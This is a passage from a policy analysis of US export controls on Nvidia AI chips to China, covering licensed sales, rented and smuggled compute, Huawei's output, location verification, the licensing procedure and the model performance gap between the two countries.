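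Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after BIS published the rule, to get a licence or stop serving them. SemiAnalysis has already tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. At the $1.60 an hour that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for an H200, that money would rent 300,000 of them for three years. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training their models in China and running them abroad, which would make sense because a company can spread inference over many small sites.

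ChinaTalk's analysts call the rule a landmark but doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick faces accusations of stalling a crackdown on diversion.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are harder to count than licensed or rented ones because buyers and sellers both have reason to hide their deals. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

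The latest figure is much higher. SemiAnalysis finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Converting that power into a number of chips requires guessing which models they are. At 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million H100s. A B300 needs perhaps 2.3 kilowatts but has 3.4 times the TPP, so 1.5 gigawatts of B300s would equal about 2.2 million H200s. The true mix is presumably in between.

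Court cases account for a small part of this. The biggest is an American indictment over $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro, an American company. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that is about 60,000 chips, or a few per cent of SemiAnalysis's total. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers in the alleged scheme, and prosecutors could win without showing that every one reached China.

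Megaspeed, a data-centre company that buys Nvidia chips in bulk, may matter more. A Megaspeed executive reportedly helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). At the same price, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 chips. Nobody has established how many, if any, left their intended data centres. Some may only have been rented to Chinese customers, which few people thought was illegal at the time.

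The largest known leak involved processor silicon made in Taiwan, not finished American chips. According to CNAS, researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to buy nearly three million pieces of this silicon from TSMC. Each Ascend 910C contains two pieces, so three million would equal more than a million H200s in computing power, if Huawei could get enough memory for them. These chips appear in the statistics as Chinese production. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent a repeat by making it harder for foreign factories to treat a chip as uncontrolled based on its designer's assurances.

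### The total

| Route | H200-equivalents | Period | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 80,000 to 140,000 | May to October 2026 | Nvidia's revenue, from Business Today |
| Rented abroad | About 1.2 million | In use in November 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled into China | 1 to 2.2 million | Up to late 2026 | SemiAnalysis, from AIAIAI.FYI |
| Made in China | About 390,000 | Forecast for 2026 | CNAS |

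These add up to between 2.7 and 3.9 million. If 1.2 million rented chips are a fifth of China's computing power, as ChinaTalk's figures suggest, the total is about 6 million chips. Much of the difference is probably older equipment, including the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia lawfully sold to China and the chips Huawei made before 2026. The rest may be error, since each estimate uses a different method.

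Even so, large errors in the estimates would not change the order of the routes. ChinaTalk's estimate for renting could be five times too high, and renting would still have supplied more than licensed sales. The same is true of smuggling. Most of the H200 chips at issue in the debate over sales to China never arrived, although they would have been the second- or third-largest source if China had bought the full allowance.

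The routes also affect one another. A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented cluster in February will want H200s more, and so will smugglers' customers. If BIS enforces the renting rule while Nvidia resumes licensed sales, some computing power will move from places where American officials have some influence to places where they have none. Neither rule deals with this, but a cap on licensed sales that took rented chips into account would.

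### Checking where the chips are

Both rules depend heavily on paperwork. An exporter must certify that H200s will not go to military users and obtain a description of how the buyer screens remote users. CNAS considers most of these safeguards almost unenforceable. A Chinese buyer can pass chips to another organisation in the same city. Chinese law also obliges companies to help the armed forces and the security services, so it is unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report a customer against the party's wishes. Exporters cannot rely on a company looking civilian either, because CSET found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the PLA were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

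The requirement that an American laboratory test each shipment is sounder, because this can be done before the chips leave. The laboratory can confirm the type and number of chips but cannot track them afterwards.

Location verification is meant to do that. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require makers of controlled chips to include a way to confirm each chip's location, and exporters to tell BIS if a chip appeared to have moved or had been tampered with. Nvidia has reportedly developed suitable technology. According to Tom's Hardware, it also now requires companies to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to remain official partners.

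The usual proposal for checking a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. Congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

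The hardware costs of this are modest, because it takes a few dozen servers in the right places and software on chips that already contain secret keys for other purposes. Investigating the results would cost more. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds might come from Guangzhou, or from a data centre just across the water from Singapore with a bad connection. Chips also break, and owners switch them off. If one chip in a hundred stopped answering for innocent reasons, officials monitoring a million chips would have 10,000 to look into. They would easily notice if a 10,000-chip cluster disappeared, but it would be almost impossible to notice the loss of the eight chips that a military laboratory might want. The secret keys are another weak point, because a national intelligence service would have good reason to try to extract them.

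The proposal also has a commercial drawback. In July 2025, after American politicians called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Buyers in other countries might also hesitate over chips that report to a foreign government, and Huawei would surely raise this concern with them. The proposal needs only a chip's rough position and no access to the user's data, but customers would have to trust that this was true.

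Location verification would help most against large-scale smuggling through countries like Malaysia, which seems to account for most of the leaked computing power. It would not prevent renting, because rented chips are already where they are supposed to be. It also would not recover the million or more chips that have probably reached China already, whose owners have no reason to let them respond to location checks.

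## Who makes the technical judgement

People with different knowledge and aims usually argue over a limit such as 21,000 TPP before BIS publishes it. BIS engineers draft the limits, and specialists from industry comment on them. Four government departments then review applications to sell particular chips, drawing on what the intelligence agencies know about the buyers. For the H200, however, President Trump announced the decision before BIS wrote the rule.

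### The usual procedure

BIS engineers try to write a limit that an exporter can check against a data sheet. They take advice from technical advisory committees, whose members mostly work for companies that make or use controlled products. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee covers computers and AI chips. In closed sessions, BIS staff explain the reasons for existing controls, and members advise on how to measure a product and whether a limit still makes sense. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can then publish a draft rule and wait for comments, put a rule into force and invite comments afterwards, or simply publish a final rule.

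BIS normally sends a licence application to the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department. Under a 1995 executive order, they have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, their representatives meet, and the chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, which votes on the application. Further appeals go to members of the cabinet and finally to the president, though very few applications get that far.

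The departments must also agree on the conditions of a licence. In The Business Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, a former Commerce official says that Commerce circulates proposed conditions and, once the departments agree, sends them to the exporter. If the exporter asks for changes, Commerce takes the request back to the other departments.

BIS engineers know how companies have got around earlier limits, but they depend on chipmakers to tell them about new products. Members of the advisory committees know those products well and can see where a badly worded definition would cause trouble, but their employers lose sales when BIS sets a low limit. The Pentagon knows what weapons and command systems need, and it has good reason to be cautious because American forces would face whatever the PLA builds. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories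 and understands simulation. The State Department has to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. The Commerce Department is responsible for both promoting and restricting American trade.

Intelligence agencies know most about buyers. They may be able to connect an ordinary-looking distributor to a military institute, but they can rarely publish their evidence, so exporters and outside researchers can't check it. Agencies probably face more criticism for missing a military buyer than for wrongly suspecting a civilian one.

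Some of the outside analysts who judge the policy helped to create it. The Wire China traces the 2022 controls partly to researchers at CSET and at a commission that Congress set up to study AI and national security. Several of them, including Chris McGuire, the critic of H200 sales, joined the Biden administration in 2021 and worked on the controls from the White House. McGuire knows the subject unusually well, but he is defending a policy he worked on. The same caution applies, less strongly, to CSET's research on the PLA's purchases.

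### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the first controls on AI chips into force in October 2022 and asked for comments afterwards. It received 43 comments on 78 topics and replied to them a year later, when it published the revised limits.

Several commenters complained that BIS should have consulted industry before issuing the rule. One wrote that BIS had abandoned a long-standing practice of getting technical advice from the public and its advisory committees before publishing rules. Another, who had dealt with BIS staff just after the release, thought the staff weren't ready to explain the rule. BIS replied that it had consulted its committees in 2022 but had needed to act quickly. It also disputed that account of its past practice, saying it had issued most of its earlier rules without publishing a draft.

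BIS argued that Chinese buyers would have stockpiled supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines if it had given six months' notice. Later events support this. In early 2025, when the industry expected limits on the H20, Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion worth of the chips in three months, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025).

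Haste also led to mistakes. The 2022 rule accidentally required licences to send certain computer technology to every country except Canada, until a commenter pointed this out and BIS corrected it. The rule's speed limit was also ambiguous, and staff worked with the Information Systems committee on what became the TPP formula. They considered publishing a manual for exporters but simplified the calculation instead.

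The committee advised on how to measure a chip. Officials argued separately, in private and for months, about how fast a chip China should be allowed to buy. One of The Wire China's sources said that Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the other three departments and the White House refused. They could all read the A800's specifications, but they disagreed about whether to accept the risk of selling a comparable chip.

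A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more influence over the limit if it had taken a different approach.

Even with this advice, the revised limits allowed the H20. The engineers best able to predict how a company might design around a limit often work for companies that would profit from doing so. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under President Biden, said her staff used the best information they had but had to keep updating the limits because that information changed.

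### The H200 decision of December 2025

Nvidia first hoped to sell China a cut-down version of its Blackwell chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked that before a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, backed the H200 as a compromise. They thought it would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead of the United States.

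The White House also wanted a chip that Beijing would accept. China had told its companies to stop buying H20s, which some officials saw as a victory for Huawei. According to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, they hoped the H200 was powerful enough for China to allow imports. The 1976 task force, by contrast, had worried about products that would help the buyer too much.

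Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the company's case directly to the president. Lutnick said the two had discussed the sale "more than a dozen times", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. Huang argued that Chinese developers who learned to work with Chinese chips might eventually challenge American leadership, while those who used American chips would remain partly dependent on them. This is a forecast about the software industry, which BIS's chip engineers have no special ability to test.

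Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later without a draft or a comment period. The BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described the rule as following the president's announcement. Trump was entitled to decide, since the president is the last stage of appeal in any licensing dispute. But when a dispute reaches the president through the usual steps, officials have already set out the arguments, and nobody has published evidence that they did so here.

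Members of both parties asked to see the reasoning behind the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence by mid-January, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He argued that officials had overrated Huawei, because its best chip contained parts that shell companies had illegally bought in Taiwan and South Korea.

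Two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pointing out that American law sets a policy of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications". The administration does not appear to have published an analysis that answers either letter.

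Most of what the public knows about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed officials. They thought Huawei's systems were comparable and that too few H200s would reach China to matter, although Semafor noted that the government had not announced a limit at the time. BIS later approved a combined 879,000 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs.

The government's 25 per cent share came from the same talks. Meeks said Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had negotiated it personally with Huang. According to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Teter had warned the company that it had no legal way to just hand over profits, and the administration used a tariff instead. The magazine, which is hostile to Trump, also reports that Nvidia gave $25 million to his White House ballroom project before the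 approval, though this does not show that the gift influenced him.

### Who wrote the conditions

BIS set the conditions of sale through the familiar procedure, but the buyers had an unusual role. In early 2026 Kessler gave Teter the proposed conditions. Nvidia sent them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and the Chinese companies suggested edits. Teter then explained the companies' position on a call with several American agencies. This account comes from a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported by Reuters in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026). It is unclear whether officials adopted any of the edits.

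On a January call with more than a dozen officials, Teter described a meeting with Trump and said, "He wants this to go fast," according to details obtained by Semafor. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises Semafor's article, reports that officials wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands, and said a requirement to identify cloud customers before shipping would be a deal-killer. For comparison, the remote-access rule BIS issued that November applies from about 760 H200s.

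Commerce replied that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the result was "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". It has a point, because a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a ban, and only buyers can say which conditions they can't meet. But the conditions are meant to keep chips away from the PLA, which the Chinese companies are legally obliged to help. Although their comments could help officials judge what was practical, they were a poor guide to whether the conditions would keep chips from the PLA.

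### Laboratory tests and exporters' promises

The laboratory that tests H200s before export must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It can choose a sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect speed against the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify the laboratory at any time.

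Sampling is a good way to detect substituted chips. If someone had replaced a tenth of a large batch with faster chips, a laboratory testing 50 at random would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one. However, nobody disputes what an H200 can do, and Nvidia would take an enormous risk by mislabelling a shipment. Reuters reported in The Business Times that many people saw the test mainly as a way to collect the 25 per cent. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so testing them in the United States brings them through American customs.

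The harder questions are about the buyer, and BIS relies on the exporter for much of the information. Nvidia must certify that no military user is involved, describe the customer's physical security, and list remote users connected to China and seven other countries. It has to learn all of this from the customer. The cap of half of American sales also depends on Nvidia's own count of those sales. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

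Nvidia's record gives some reason for concern. Bloomberg found that Nvidia understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips in its disclosures to the government, according to Freedom Bunker's summary. Meeks said that Teter did not know of any checks by Nvidia on H200s after they reached China. Meeks and Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came away from interviews with Huang and Teter thinking that nobody was in charge of export compliance. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge, but Teter said it wasn't really him.

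These accounts of private interviews come from two lawmakers who oppose the sales. Mast nevertheless credited Teter with detailed knowledge of Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government. Nvidia says it has a team that works to keep its chips from bad actors.

Congress depends on sellers for technical advice too. According to Semafor's sources, Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that making chips report their location would require entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was requiring some customers to use its tracking software. Nvidia calls this software new, so its earlier statement may have been partly true. Staff without an engineering background had no good way to judge it.

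Nvidia also has far more lobbyists than it used to. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* puts its lobbying spending at $90,000 in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025, when it had 34 lobbyists.

### The licence records

The law generally bars the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from publishing licence applications because they contain business secrets. BIS can give them to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee on request, according to its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). The committee can then publish them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

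Mast's committee did this on 19 November 2026. Its announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The records cover Nvidia and AMD chips and run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. None of the approved chips had shipped by then.

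Four of the approved buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* gives the dates on which the Pentagon listed them:

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon list at approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |
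| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |
| All buyers | 3.4 million | 879,000 | |

Tencent, the only one of the four companies on the Pentagon's list at the time, received 17 per cent of the approvals. The four together received 31 per cent, but that figure makes it look as though officials ignored the Pentagon's judgement on all of them. Officials did have some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon had added them to the list in February 2026 and then quickly withdrawn the update.

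Being on the list does not bar exports to a company, so approving Tencent's purchase was lawful. The approval is still puzzling, because the Pentagon is one of the departments that review licences. BIS says all four departments sign off on the final conditions. If they did so for Tencent, the Pentagon agreed to terms for selling 150,000 chips to a company it considered linked to the Chinese military. It may have thought the conditions made the sale safe enough, or that the White House had already settled the matter.

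BIS appears to have applied a flat limit to each buyer. ARY News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), a Reuters article from May, reported that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s. Alibaba was approved for 75,000, and Tencent for 75,000 from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. A flat limit is simple and treats companies equally, but it doesn't reflect how close a company is to the PLA, how many chips it already has, or what it could train with 75,000 more.

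According to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), the committee said Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Officials can't use a rating that never varies to tell a risky buyer from a safe one. RedState, a conservative news site, points to an application of 6 April 2026 to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. The New York Times and a research firm traced the buyer's ownership to a Chinese company that also owns most of a maker of radar and missile components. An application isn't an approval, but a seller that had checked this buyer should not have rated the risk as low.

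The Commerce Department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). BIS added that it had told Congress about both approved and rejected applications. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*).

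Neither reply explains why 150,000 was a safe number for Tencent. The conditions may still be good ones, and BIS either refused or did not decide on about three-quarters of the chips that companies asked to sell.

### Fewer experts and little public evidence

The Wire China reported that by September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Matthew Boreman, its most senior expert on export controls, had left early that year. The White House closed the National Security Council office that had helped to design the Biden-era controls, and the State Department closed its office for critical technologies. One former official compared this to building a nuclear non-proliferation system "with no physicists".

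Most of the people describing these losses had worked on the earlier policy, and some had lost their jobs. The State Department said its changes removed duplication. But industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* also show an effect on licensing. Licences to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, up from 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications that year, or about 150 each working day. The January 2026 rule then gave its staff a new kind of case that requires knowledge of both AI and Chinese companies.

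BIS had been moving away from such cases. In a summary of its licensing data, it called its approach more durable and effective than "focusing solely on particular entities and case-by-case license reviews" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

Secrecy makes it hard for outside experts to fill the gap. In the 1990s Goodman and colleagues published most of their figures for supercomputers, so government auditors could identify the ones that lacked evidence. Outsiders learned how many AI chips each Chinese company could buy only when Mast released the records, six months after the last entry. One commenter on the 2022 controls had asked BIS to publish complete statistics on pending, refused and conditional licences, leaving out business secrets. BIS replied that, apart from requests by congressional committees, the law required it to withhold certain kinds of information unless release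 was in the national interest, and that any data it did release would be accurate. Those totals would have shown in the spring that BIS was approving hundreds of thousands of chips, though they would not have named Tencent.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress a formal role, borrowing from the procedure for large foreign arms sales. Commerce would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a sale by passing a joint resolution in that time (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would also have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After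 Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

Opponents objected that the bill would take power from the president. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) quotes Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, warning that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight" sales to China. That misdescribes the review procedure, which would let Congress block a licence but not grant one. Sacks endorsed a post criticising the bill for limiting Trump's authority, which it would do. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying points.

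Congress would find it hard to block a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Early notice would probably matter more. Lawmakers would have learned of Tencent's 150,000 chips before the approval and could have questioned Commerce in time to affect the decision. They would still need engineers who don't work for Nvidia to help them understand the answers.

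In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last consent needed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the version in the package as an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips, with measures against remote access. The ban would take the decision on Blackwell away from BIS and the president for that period. She does not mention the 30-day review, so it is unclear whether it survived. Without it, officials could go on licensing H200s much as before.

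### What experts can settle

Engineers can establish what a chip does, confirm it in a laboratory, and calculate how long a given number of chips would take to train a model. How many chips China can make is also a question of fact, though it is harder to measure. In June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Two months later Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough to export. Analysts with access to intelligence could have told them who was closer to the truth.

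Experts can't settle what the controls are for. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military reason for them was "a nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition. He argued that the PLA would get the AI it wanted whether or not China could buy the H20. An official who agreed with him might set the same limit as one who feared the PLA, but would have no reason to care whether a chip went to Tencent or a missile institute.

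Technical experts also cannot decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a Chinese company applies to buy 75,000 H200s. Engineers can calculate that those chips would take about eight months to complete a training run that 200,000 chips could finish in three. Nvidia would earn roughly $2 billion and the US government about $500 million. Intelligence analysts could estimate how likely the PLA would be to use the resulting model, though much less confidently. An official would still have to decide whether the money, and any influence gained by selling American chips, was worth that risk.

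Officials could make better use of experts by deciding on the risk first. If they decided, for example, that no Chinese company should be able to complete such a run in less than two years, engineers could work out that a company should have no more than 25,000 H200s. The limit would be lower for a company that already owned good chips or rented them abroad, and BIS would have to find out how many it had.

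## Whether the restrictions have slowed military AI

Even if the limits are well chosen, they have slowed Chinese military AI only if they left China with less computing power, that shortage weakened or delayed Chinese models, and the PLA fielded AI later as a result.

Analysts can roughly estimate China's computing power and compare its models with American ones fairly carefully, but nobody has published a measurement of how fast the PLA adopts AI. The effect of the restrictions is also hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same years, including smuggling, copying from American models and Beijing's own import policy.

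### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else does, so Epoch worked out how much memory the company could get for each kind of chip:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
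| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 335,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column is calculated from each chip's TPP. Epoch's total for Huawei is about 880,000 H200-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. Across Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's share is at most 6 per cent.

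More than two-fifths of Huawei's total depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

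Huawei's output is low mainly because of separate controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines. The best process at SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The limits on selling finished chips matter because they stop Chinese companies from making up the shortfall with Nvidia's products.

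Most other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited a range from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, equivalent to roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H200s. CNAS forecast about 390,000. McGuire's December 2025 CFR article gave a middle forecast of one million Huawei chips for 2026 and an "aggressive" one of two million. He assumed that half would be 910Cs and half 950s, so two million would equal about 1.3 million H200s. The highest of these figures is about six times the lowest, but only about 6 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship.

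China's total stock of computing power, which includes imported and rented chips, is harder to estimate. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the total at 4.6 million H200-equivalents and expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it from American-designed chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two smaller figures. One analyst counted chips and reached 2.7 million, and a colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI companies needed and reached 2.8 million. But the colleague had already seen the first figure and admitted to a good deal of guessing, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

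Nvidia's past sales allow a crude estimate of how much computing power China would have bought without the controls. McGuire writes that China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H200-equivalents, at least as much computing power as the Institute for Progress thinks China now has. The real number would probably be much lower, because American companies have greatly increased their orders and TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone, but even a quarter of the estimate would exceed Huawei's whole output.

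Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. Only about a tenth to a sixth of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved arrived. According to Hindustan Times, many H200s are sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in. The 750,000 or so chips that never arrived equal about a sixth of the Institute for Progress's total for China, and American restrictions deserve little credit for keeping them out. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. China may be refusing the H200 for the same reason, this time to get Blackwell chips, or because it prefers Huawei's chips.

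### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It adapted a method that examiners use to mark school tests, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, assuming that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. V4 performed roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher than V4, which means it would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

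On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag differs because it used different tests. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 5 to 7 percentage points on public tests of science and bug-fixing, but by 33 or 34 on two tests whose questions are not public. Questions on the internet can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results, which makes its estimate more believable than the two-month figure. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

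Even a careful estimate of the lag in months depends partly on method, because companies release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely have the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or compare smooth trend lines drawn through both countries' results. Either of the model-to-model comparisons over- or underestimates the gap. CAISI used trend lines.

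By other measures, the gap looks almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the top American model 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, people preferred the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent, even though the votes would be the same.

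The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a similar result from Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had narrowed to 3 per cent in October from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek has made real progress, but a few points can represent many months of work when the leading scores are close together, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

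Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called this its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company would train its models more slowly, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thought his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. These statements are probably sincere, because admitting to a shortage worries investors, though executives may like having a foreign government to blame for delays.

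### Why the lag is not longer

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. Since the computing used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, that advantage equals about 21 months of growth. Yet the institute finds that Chinese models trail by only six and a half months. According to Heffernan, the institute calculates that the computing advantage alone should produce a lag of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lag by distilling the outputs of American models.

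Distillation saves a developer the work of producing good training examples, which now takes much of the computing at the leading companies. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, the refinement of a model after its basic training, will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, a Beijing developer, credits its progress to its own changes in model design.

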